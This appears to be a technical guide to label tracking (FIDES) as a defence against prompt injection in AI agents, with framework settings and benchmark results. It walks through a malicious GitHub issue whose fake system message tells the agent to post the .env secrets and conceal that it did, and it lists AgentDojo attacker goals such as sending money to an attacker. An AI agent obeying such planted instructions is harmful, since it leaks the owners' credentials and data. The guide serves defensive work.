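FlowSeal also withheld much of the data that it should have released. In a separate test, the requests were legitimate and the owners granted consent whenever the agent asked. The agent delivered only 32.7% of the requested items with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with four prompt-based defences. The main reason seems to be that the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

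## Adding label tracking to an existing agent

A team can add label tracking to a working agent without changing its model, because the new code runs around the tool calls. Most of the work lies in deciding what each tool brings in and what it may send out:

1. List every tool as a source, a sink or both.
2. Label what each source returns.
3. State what each sink accepts.
4. Insert code before and after every tool call.
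5. Run the agent without blocking anything.
6. Read the log and correct the labels and rules.
7. Turn on enforcement.

The documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework applies most of these steps to a small agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The framework's label tracking is called FIDES, after the system by Costa and colleagues.

### Four tools and their rules

The bug-sorting agent has four tools:

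| Tool | What it brings in | What it changes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_issue | A stranger's report: untrusted, and public or private to match the repository | Nothing | May run in any context |
| read_file | A repository file: trusted and private | Nothing | None |
| post_comment | Nothing new | Publishes text | The context must be public |
| write_file | Nothing new | The repository | The context must be trusted |

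A developer defines a sink's rules as properties of the tool. Setting `accepts_untrusted` to false makes the tool reject an untrusted context, and `max_allowed_confidentiality` sets the highest secrecy level the tool accepts.

In the example, the rule for post_comment covers only secrecy, so a planted instruction could still make the agent post a misleading public comment. According to Microsoft's launch post, the framework refuses post_comment whenever the context contains untrusted content, but the example's rule does not require this. Adding `accepts_untrusted: False` would enforce the refusal, but the agent could then no longer reply to an issue after reading its text.

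The label on read_file is also too coarse. It marks every file private, although the framework has a higher level, user_identity, for credentials. That does no harm while the agent can send data out only through public comments. If the team later added a tool that writes to an internal wiki and accepts private data, the agent could copy passwords there.

The list must include tools that the agent acquires while running. Since version 1.20, from October 2026, the framework has labeled tools discovered through MCP before the agent can call them, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes*. Version 1.21 added a warning for CodeAct tools, which let the model write and run code, because some of them can't support FIDES enforcement. A team that relies on FIDES checks should remove any CodeAct tool that can't support them or restrict what its code can reach.

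### The code around each call

Middleware is code that a framework runs before or after an operation. In the Agent Framework, the policy middleware compares the context label with the tool's rule before each tool call, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. The tracking middleware reads the labels on the tool's result and updates the context label. It can also move untrusted text into the variable store, which holds the contents of hidden variables.

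A developer attaches both pieces with one object, SecureAgentConfig, which also gives the agent its instructions and tools for handling hidden variables. Its main settings are:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | On | Replaces untrusted results with hidden variables |
| `allow_untrusted_tools` | Empty | Names tools that may run in an untrusted context |
| `enable_policy_enforcement` | On | When off, the framework tracks labels but blocks nothing |
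| `block_on_violation` | On | Stops a forbidden call and returns an error |
| `approval_on_violation` | Off | Asks a person instead, overriding the setting above |
| `enable_audit_log` | On | Records calls that the policy stops or sends for approval |
| `quarantine_chat_client` | None | Supplies the quarantined model |

These settings give three modes. Microsoft recommends blocking outright in production where trust is low, and asking a person during development or interactive use. With enforcement off, the agent does a dry run.

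### The malicious issue, with its text visible

In Microsoft's example, an outsider opens an issue about a failed build on macOS. The outsider includes a fake system message below the error message, claiming that a maintainer has approved access to the repository's secrets. The fake message tells the agent to read the secrets file `.env`, post its contents as a reply, and not mention the instruction.

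Suppose the developer has turned hiding off and approvals on, and the planner believes the message:

| Call | Label on the result | Context label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | U, public | U, public | Allow |
| Read `.env` | T, private | U, private | Allow |
| Post the contents as a comment | No result yet | U, private | Ask a person, because the tool accepts only public data |

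If the issue had instead contained an instruction to overwrite a build file, the framework would have blocked the call because the context was untrusted.

The secrets stay off the public page but enter the planner's context, so the company that hosts the model receives them. For the rest of the run, the agent also needs approval to post any comment, even a harmless request for more details.

The person who gets the approval request can still cause the leak by approving it. The request shows the tool and the label that caused the refusal, and Microsoft admits that its approvals are coarse. A maintainer who sees only that post_comment needs approval because the context is private may not realise that the comment contains passwords. Blocking the call is safer here, since a bug-sorting agent has no good reason to publish private files.

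Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the second call, `read_file`, is allowed. It says `allow_untrusted_tools` lists the tools that may run in an untrusted context. The example lists only `read_issue`, yet `read_file` still runs in the walk-through. If the installed version blocked `read_file`, the attack would fail one step earlier, but the agent also couldn't quote source code after reading an issue. A developer can check whether it does with one test call.

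### The same issue, with its text hidden

When hiding is on, the planner receives a variable name and a label instead of the issue, and even the issue's title and author are hidden. To find out what the issue is about, the planner sends the variable and a question to the quarantined model.

That model may follow the fake system message, but it has no tools for opening `.env`. The planner never receives the instruction, so it has no reason to open the file. If it opened the file for some other reason, the private label would still keep the contents out of a public comment.

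Hiding the issue's text also lets the agent do more afterwards. The context stays trusted unless the planner inspects the issue, so a maintainer can still ask the agent to correct a typo in a file after it has fetched a stranger's issue. If the text were visible, the write_file call would be blocked.

The planner needs some information about the issue to classify it. Microsoft's documentation describes the quarantined model's answer going back into the variable store, but also describes the main model reasoning over the summary. A developer can check whether summaries reach the planner by putting a distinctive phrase in a test issue and searching the planner's messages for it.

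The quarantined model answers one question at a time and can't continue a conversation. If its summary leaves out the operating system, for example, the planner has to query the original issue again. This setup suits short reports better than long investigations.

### Running without blocking

Microsoft advises teams to add FIDES to an existing agent with enforcement off, watch the audit log for calls it would have blocked, and turn enforcement on when false alarms are rare enough. The agent's behaviour will probably still change with enforcement off, because the tracking middleware still runs and hides untrusted text from the model. For a true dry run, the developer should also turn off `auto_hide_untrusted`. The developer could then do a second dry run with hiding on to see how well the agent works without reading untrusted text.

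An empty log can mean that the agent is safe or that the checks aren't working. Before relying on an empty log, the team should plant a violation for every sink, for example by telling the agent to post a private test file publicly. This also tests whether the log records violations during a dry run, since the description of the log setting mentions only calls that the framework blocked or sent for approval.

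For each remaining entry, the developer must decide whether the call should have gone ahead. If it should have, they can label the source more precisely or hide its text. Adding the sink to `allow_untrusted_tools` would be quicker, but it could let an outsider steer that tool.

### Common faults

The documented settings and defaults suggest how the usual mistakes would appear:

| Fault | What the log would show | What to check |
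|---|---|---|
| Everything blocked | Violations in almost every run, starting after the same early call | Whether a tool that every run uses has no label, or one that is too strict |
| Nothing blocked | No entries, even for planted violations | Whether the developer attached SecureAgentConfig, turned on the log and gave the sinks rules |
| Missing integrity label | Violations that blame untrusted data after the agent has read only trusted sources | The label on each source in that run |
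| Missing secrecy label | No entry when the agent posts a private test file | Whether the file's source fell back to "public" |
| Sink without a rule | No entries for that tool, although the agent calls it often | The properties on the tool |

The last two faults are the most dangerous because they leave no trace in the audit log of violations. To find them, the team needs to compare that log with a separate record of every tool call. Any tool that sends data out but never appears in the audit log is worth testing with a deliberate violation.

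The effect of a missing label may also depend on the version. Microsoft's launch post of May 2026 listed "trusted" and "public" as the defaults for a tool the developer forgot to label, but the documentation lists "untrusted" and "public". Under the launch post's defaults, an unlabeled tool would let an attacker's text through with no entry recorded.

Another fault affects the agent's answers without breaking any rule. If the developer hides untrusted text but doesn't supply a quarantined model, the framework returns placeholder text instead of summaries. The agent then sorts bug reports using that placeholder text, and the log looks normal.

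### GitHub Copilot CLI

Developers who use GitHub Copilot CLI can try its experimental label tracking without writing middleware. When started with the setting `FIDES_IFC=true`, the program shows a dialog if a call breaks a rule. GitHub's MCP server sends labels if its configuration includes the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`.

According to Microsoft, the program enforces built-in rules for only some tools from GitHub's server and doesn't support other MCP servers. A developer could therefore stop private code from reaching a public issue and still have another tool that can send it elsewhere. Until coverage improves, it is safer to disable any uncovered tool that can send data out.

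### A gateway for servers without labels

Alex's company needs reader lists instead of the Agent Framework's three secrecy levels. Microsoft's open-source gateway supports reader lists and covers selected tools in Microsoft's Work IQ servers for mail, Teams and other office data.

To add another server, a developer has to supply three things for each tool:

1. A schema that describes the structure of the tool's results.
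2. A Python function that works out the result's labels from the labels on the arguments.
3. A policy, either one of the built-in ones or a new one in Rego, a language for writing access rules.

The gateway sends each policy to the client along with the tool's description. Before calling the tool, the client can submit the planned call and its labels to another tool, eval_policy, which returns "allow", "deny" or "ask".

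The client's own code has to request this decision and act on it. If the planner were responsible for calling eval_policy, a planted instruction could cause the planner to skip the check.

Writing all three parts for a server with dozens of tools is a lot of work. Relying on MCP annotations is quicker but less precise. For example, Microsoft suggests that a person could review every call to a tool marked as destructive.

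### Changes by December 2026

FIDES first shipped as an experimental feature in version 1.3.0 of the framework's Python package. According to the documentation, a .NET version was coming soon. The .NET release notes that Releasebot collected for October and early November don't mention one, although an earlier release could have added it.

The Python releases from that autumn fixed several weaknesses related to the check. Since version 1.25, the framework has blocked calls when a tool's policy is invalid, and it replaces a variable name with the hidden text only after policy approval. Version 1.26, from November, ties each approval to the exact call the framework stored. It also lets developers label text that other components add to the prompt, such as saved memories.

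Version 1.26 also treats restored messages without labels more cautiously. When the model's provider stores the conversation, the framework stops if it can't match the saved labels to that history. These changes protect old sessions but could cause a sudden rise in blocked calls after an upgrade, so teams should test saved conversations as well as new ones.

On 17 November, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, both containing code that steals credentials. Microsoft announced on 25 November that both were gone from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The framework's code repository, which holds the FIDES sample programs, was still offline with no date for its return. Labels can't stop an attack like this, because the malicious code runs with the same access as the policy check. Teams should specify the exact version they install and replace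 any credentials that either version could have read.

Developers mostly have to turn label tracking on themselves. Besides the Agent Framework and Copilot CLI, Microsoft points to GitHub's agentic workflows as a similar system. Microsoft owns GitHub, so these products don't show that the wider industry has adopted the technique. CaMeL is a research system, and Claude Code's Auto Mode relies on a model's judgement instead of labels. Companies also have no agreed format for exchanging labels between their tools. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol, so that each team wouldn't have to write its own for the same servers.

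## Measuring security, completed tasks and cost

An operator who turns on label checks will want to know how many attacks they stop, how much useful work they block and what they add to the bill. Most of the published answers come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that scores what an agent did to a simulated inbox or bank account. (TaintBench, by contrast, scores how well a tool traces influence.)

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

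*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated settings, each with its own data and tools. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, and the benchmark hides instructions for it in text an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks, first version | Example of an attacker's goal |
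|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

AgentDojo pairs each user task with every injection task in the same setting, so the 97 user tasks in its first version gave 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 test cases. The benchmark has grown since then. Costa and colleagues count 36 injection tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

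After each run, ordinary code inspects the result, for example to see whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The code produces three rates:

- The task completion rate is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
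- The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that an agent is secure. In the first version, one travel attack told the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, often because the agent did only one of the two tasks.

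Results also depend on the choice of tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter, a simple defence in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only read data, while the attacks have to send or change something. In 17% of the pairs of user task and attack, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter couldn't help.

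### FIDES on GPT-4o

Costa and colleagues tested their planners with an AgentDojo attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The table gives each planner's averages over five runs with GPT-4o. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figures are out of date, but they still show how the planners compare with one another.

| Planner | Real injections | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
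|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variable-passing, no checks | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the unprotected basic planner in 152 of AgentDojo's 900-odd pairs, or about one in six, although Costa and colleagues write that almost all of them succeeded.

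Hiding data without checking policies gave FIDES about the same protection as the tool filter, which let 20 injections through. The planner could still reveal an untrusted variable and then follow the instructions in it. The variable-passing planner could not reveal variables, so it was safe even without policy checks, but it completed far fewer tasks.

The checks more than halved the basic planner's completion rate in every setting except travel. FIDES lost much less when the checks were turned on, and beat the checked basic planner in the same three settings. In travel, where an untrusted context blocks little, the basic planner did better, by 73.0% to 41.0%, because GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. (The basic planner's apparent improvement from 70.0% to 73.0% is within the variation between runs.)

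Some of the completed tasks were also lucky guesses. Costa and colleagues classify every travel task as requiring data that the variable-passing planner can't see, yet with GPT-4o the planner completed 43% of them. It sometimes named the right hotel without having seen any ratings. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, the same planner completed 2%. The lower score reflects better behavior, because a planner that lacks information does better to stop than to guess.

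### The o1 results and the two utility gaps

With the policy checks off, hiding and revealing data in FIDES lowers task completion compared with the basic planner. The paper's introduction reports a drop of 6.3% with o1, and a later section reports a drop of 23.7% with GPT-4o.

| Planner | Workspace, o1 | Travel, o1 | Banking, o1 | Slack, o1 | Average, o1 | Average, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
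| Basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| FIDES, no checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 60.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% | 50.0% |

The gaps are the percentage-point differences between the first two rows in the average columns. The two models did equally well with the basic planner, so the improvement came from o1's better use of variables and the quarantined model. o1 is also an old model now.

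With the checks on, as an operator would run them, FIDES instead completed a larger share of tasks than the basic planner, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. These averages give each setting equal weight, although workspace has twice as many tasks as travel. Weighting every task equally raises the GPT-4o difference to about 11 points and leaves the o1 difference almost unchanged.

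The total loss in completed tasks from adding protection is larger than any of these figures. Replacing an unprotected basic planner with FIDES with checks lowered the average completion rate from 84.3% to 50.0% with GPT-4o, and from 84.0% to 60.8% with o1.

### What zero attacks means

AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. For example, if any attack arrived in the body of an email, they marked all email bodies as untrusted. The defender therefore knew in advance every place an attack could come from.

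That is a fair way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether a developer would have chosen the right labels. For example, the benchmark result doesn't cover a planted instruction that Priya forwards from her trusted address.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested RTBAS on AgentDojo. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy, but in one workspace case it didn't track the injected text because that text was in data labelled as written by the user.

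The finding of zero successful attacks also depends on what counts as an attack. With checks on, AgentDojo's code still counted 20 successful attacks against the basic planner and three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed and rejected all of them. The code counts one Slack attack as successful when the agent asks to invite a new user, even if the policy blocks the request. A travel attack creates a calendar event with no participants, which their policies allow, and another only changes the text shown to the user. These exclusions are reasonable, but an operator who cares about false calendar entries would count the calendar attack.

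Nor does the zero cover constrained output, which the tests left out.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues argue that an evaluation should also count how often an agent needs a person's approval, and they propose two measures of autonomy. If *v*(*i*) is the number of calls in task *i* that fail the policy check, and *n* is the number of tasks, then

HITL load = the sum of *v*(*i*) over all completed tasks,

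TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose Alex gives his assistant four tasks. It completes one without approval, one with a single approval and one with three approvals, and it fails the fourth. The HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%. TCR@∞, which allows unlimited approvals, is also 75%.

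Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to compare four agents on AgentDojo. The first was a basic agent without labels that needed approval for every consequential call. The second was the same agent with labels, which needed approval only when a check failed. The others were FIDES and Prudentia, their own planner that knows the rules. These are the results with GPT-5, the newest model they tested:

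| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With unlimited approvals | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every ten or eleven tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about one for every two.

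### Why the usual comparison misleads

Earlier papers, including the one on FIDES, compared a protected agent that had to stop at every failed check with an unprotected agent that could do anything. In the table, this comparison gives a 15-point gap between FIDES (57.1%) and the basic agent (72.3%). The gap is a misleading measure of the effect of security because FIDES got no help, while the basic agent is safe only if someone reviews its consequential calls.

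Kolluri and colleagues point out that real products often require this review. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools automatically but asks the user before other calls. If neither agent can ask for help, FIDES completes 57.1% of tasks and the basic agent 35.1%. If both can ask without limit, FIDES completes 78.9% and the basic agent 72.3%.

An operator who already lets an unprotected agent act without review gets 72.3% of tasks completed. Switching to FIDES without approvals would lower that by 15 percentage points. Switching to Prudentia would avoid the loss, since it completed 72.7% on its own.

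HITL load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can get a low score by failing the tasks that need approvals. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of only 7.8, but it completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent. The measure also counts endorsing a long email as one intervention, the same as approving a single call.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every call in a harmless run and refuse every call caused by an injection. Real users get tired and click "yes", which would make the agents that ask for approval most often less safe than this assumption implies. Some approvals would still be needed even with perfect labels, because a policy check can't detect when the model has misunderstood the user's request.

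### Prudentia needs a capable model

The advantage over FIDES depends heavily on the model:

| Model | FIDES, completed with no approvals | Prudentia, completed with no approvals | FIDES, HITL load | Prudentia, HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

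Explaining the rules to the planner made it perform worse with GPT-4o but better with the three reasoning models, with GPT-5 improving by far the most. Part of the gain came from tasks that don't require the planner to read untrusted data, where FIDES sometimes revealed a variable unnecessarily and then couldn't make the call it needed. On tasks where the planner must read the data, Prudentia reduced the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load by up to 2.5 times, mainly by choosing between one early endorsement and several later approvals.

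### WASP

Prudentia also stopped every attack on WASP's simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, each written in two ways and paired with two user tasks, for a total of 84 cases. Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it diverted the agent from the user's task at all, even if the attacker gained nothing.

Prudentia needed no approvals with any of the four models tested. The basic agent averaged between 1.0 and 3.7, because nearly every click and keystroke on a website counts as consequential. Prudentia also completed more tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and tied in the other. On Reddit with o3-mini, for example, it completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the basic agent. The planted text often confused the basic agent but never reached Prudentia.

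This is close to an ideal case for hidden variables, since neither user task requires the agent to read the post. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES did about as well, so WASP shows the value of hiding data more than that of planning around the rules. They didn't test GPT-5 on WASP.

### RTBAS and CaMeL

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on the first version of AgentDojo. Without attacks, RTBAS completed 10% fewer tasks than an undefended agent when another language model judged which inputs mattered, and 7.4% fewer when it used attention scores instead. In the travel and workspace suites, it did about 5% better than the undefended agent on average.

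Slack was much harder, and the agent completed only 33% of tasks with attention scores and 22% with the judge, because many of the tasks tell it to read a website and act on its contents. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe and think a user should confirm them. RTBAS skipped every call that broke the policy instead of asking for approval, so these scores are for an agent working alone.

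Under attack, the loss shrank to less than 1% with the judge and 3% with attention scores. Both losses are measured against an undefended agent that was also under attack and completed fewer of its users' tasks as a result.

This evidence does not justify ranking RTBAS above FIDES, because the two papers used different versions of the benchmark and each team wrote its own labels and policies. A looser rule for one commonly used tool could easily change a system's score by more than the gap between the two.

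Kolluri and colleagues give no separate figure for CaMeL, only that CaMeL and FIDES lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. This is rough at best, since FIDES's average with GPT-4o was 34 points below the unprotected basic planner's, and 46 points below in banking. The figure shows that CaMeL also lowered completion substantially, but it isn't a score for CaMeL alone. Like the FIDES results, it compares an agent that had to work alone with an unrestricted one.

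### Tokens, time and money

Hiding data adds model calls, and each extra call resends the conversation. The table shows the average cost of a banking task with GPT-4o. The first three rows come from Zhong and colleagues and the last three from Kolluri and colleagues.

| Agent | Cost per task | Multiple of the same paper's basic agent | Time or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.47 cents | 1 | 4.4 seconds |
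| RTBAS, attention scores | 2.75 cents | 1.9 | 8.7 seconds |
| RTBAS, judge | 3.17 cents | 2.2 | 9.7 seconds |
| Basic, with labels | 0.38 cents | 1 | 2.9 turns |
| FIDES | 1.54 cents | 4.1 | 4.5 turns |
| Prudentia | 3.86 cents | 10.3 | 6.2 turns |

The two papers' basic agents differ fourfold in price on the same set of tasks, so only the cost multiples are worth comparing. Zhong and colleagues measured only the banking tasks. On the workspace tasks, the multiples were smaller, at 1.6 for FIDES and 3.8 for Prudentia.

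Attaching and checking labels uses almost no tokens, because ordinary code does both. The extra tokens come from quarantined queries, Prudentia's planning steps and the long instructions that teach the model to use variables. In the travel tasks, the average input was 2,880 tokens for the basic planner with labels, 16,537 for FIDES and 37,249 for Prudentia. About 87% of Prudentia's input was text the model provider had already processed and cached, which makes it cheaper and faster to process than the same amount of new text.

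Kolluri and colleagues estimated these costs from their logs and didn't record how long the runs took. They give no costs for GPT-5, the model with which Prudentia had its most favorable results. They hadn't tried to make Prudentia efficient. Costa and colleagues suggest that FIDES could ask the quarantined model several questions at once and run independent tool calls in parallel.

The highest average cost, 6.3 cents for a travel task with Prudentia, is still small compared with the cost of interrupting an office worker. The delay probably matters more to Alex, since a travel task with GPT-4o took Prudentia about nine turns and the basic planner four or five. With GPT-4o, Prudentia also cost more than FIDES but completed fewer tasks on its own.

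A defence can also save money. In the RTBAS tests, the tool filter cut the cost of a banking task from 1.47 cents to 0.87 cents, probably because the model had fewer tool descriptions to process.

### Results on newer models

The reruns in the Prudentia paper are the most useful 2026 update on FIDES. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.3% of tasks without approvals, close to the 51.7% in the original results when every task counts equally. However, the unprotected basic agent completed 72.2% in the rerun and about 82% in the original. Because this baseline differs by about ten points between the two papers, it is better to compare agents only within the same experiment.

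Six of the people who built FIDES also co-wrote the Prudentia paper, so the reruns aren't independent. Evidence from other researchers is less direct. In 2026, Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and found strong protection and a large drop in completed tasks on most models. Girrens and Wang saw a similar drop when they turned on strict label checks in SPA, and Kravchenko and colleagues measured APPA on other benchmarks. GPT-5 is no longer a current model. Since FIDES and Prudentia both improved with better models, today's best models would probably complete more tasks than these figures show, but how many more is unknown.

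### Checking a reported result

These questions help in judging a claim that a defence "stops all attacks" or "costs only a few percent":

1. Did both agents have the same access to approvals? A protected agent working alone belongs beside an unprotected agent that also has to stop before each consequential call.
2. Who chose the labels, and did they know where the attacks would be? The most convincing test would have one team write the labels and another choose where to attack.
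3. What counted as a successful attack? The answer should cover blocked calls, false text shown to the user and harmful actions that the policy allows.
4. Did the attacker adapt to this defence? For label tracking, that means looking for mislabelled fields and exempt tools. Rewording the same email proves little. Debenedetti and colleagues raised success by another 10% just by using the best of four wordings for each task, which matters for a classifier but shouldn't matter to a label check.
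5. Could the agent have guessed? A score on tasks that the agent shouldn't be able to solve reveals how often it did.
6. Which features were switched on? A result without constrained output, reader lists or argument checks doesn't cover an agent that relies on them.
7. Which model ran the test, and did the developers tune their prompts on the same tasks? Costa and colleagues tuned theirs on the workspace tasks, where FIDES with GPT-4o then had its highest completion rate.
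8. Does the cost include every quarantined query, judge and retry? A price per task also needs the completion rate beside it, because failed tasks cost money too.
9. Do the tasks resemble the agent's real work? AgentDojo starts afresh for each task, so it misses attacks that wait in memory. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of its outside instructions are helpful, so an agent that ignores every stranger will fail there. An assistant like Alex's, which has to act on other people's emails, faces the same problem every day.
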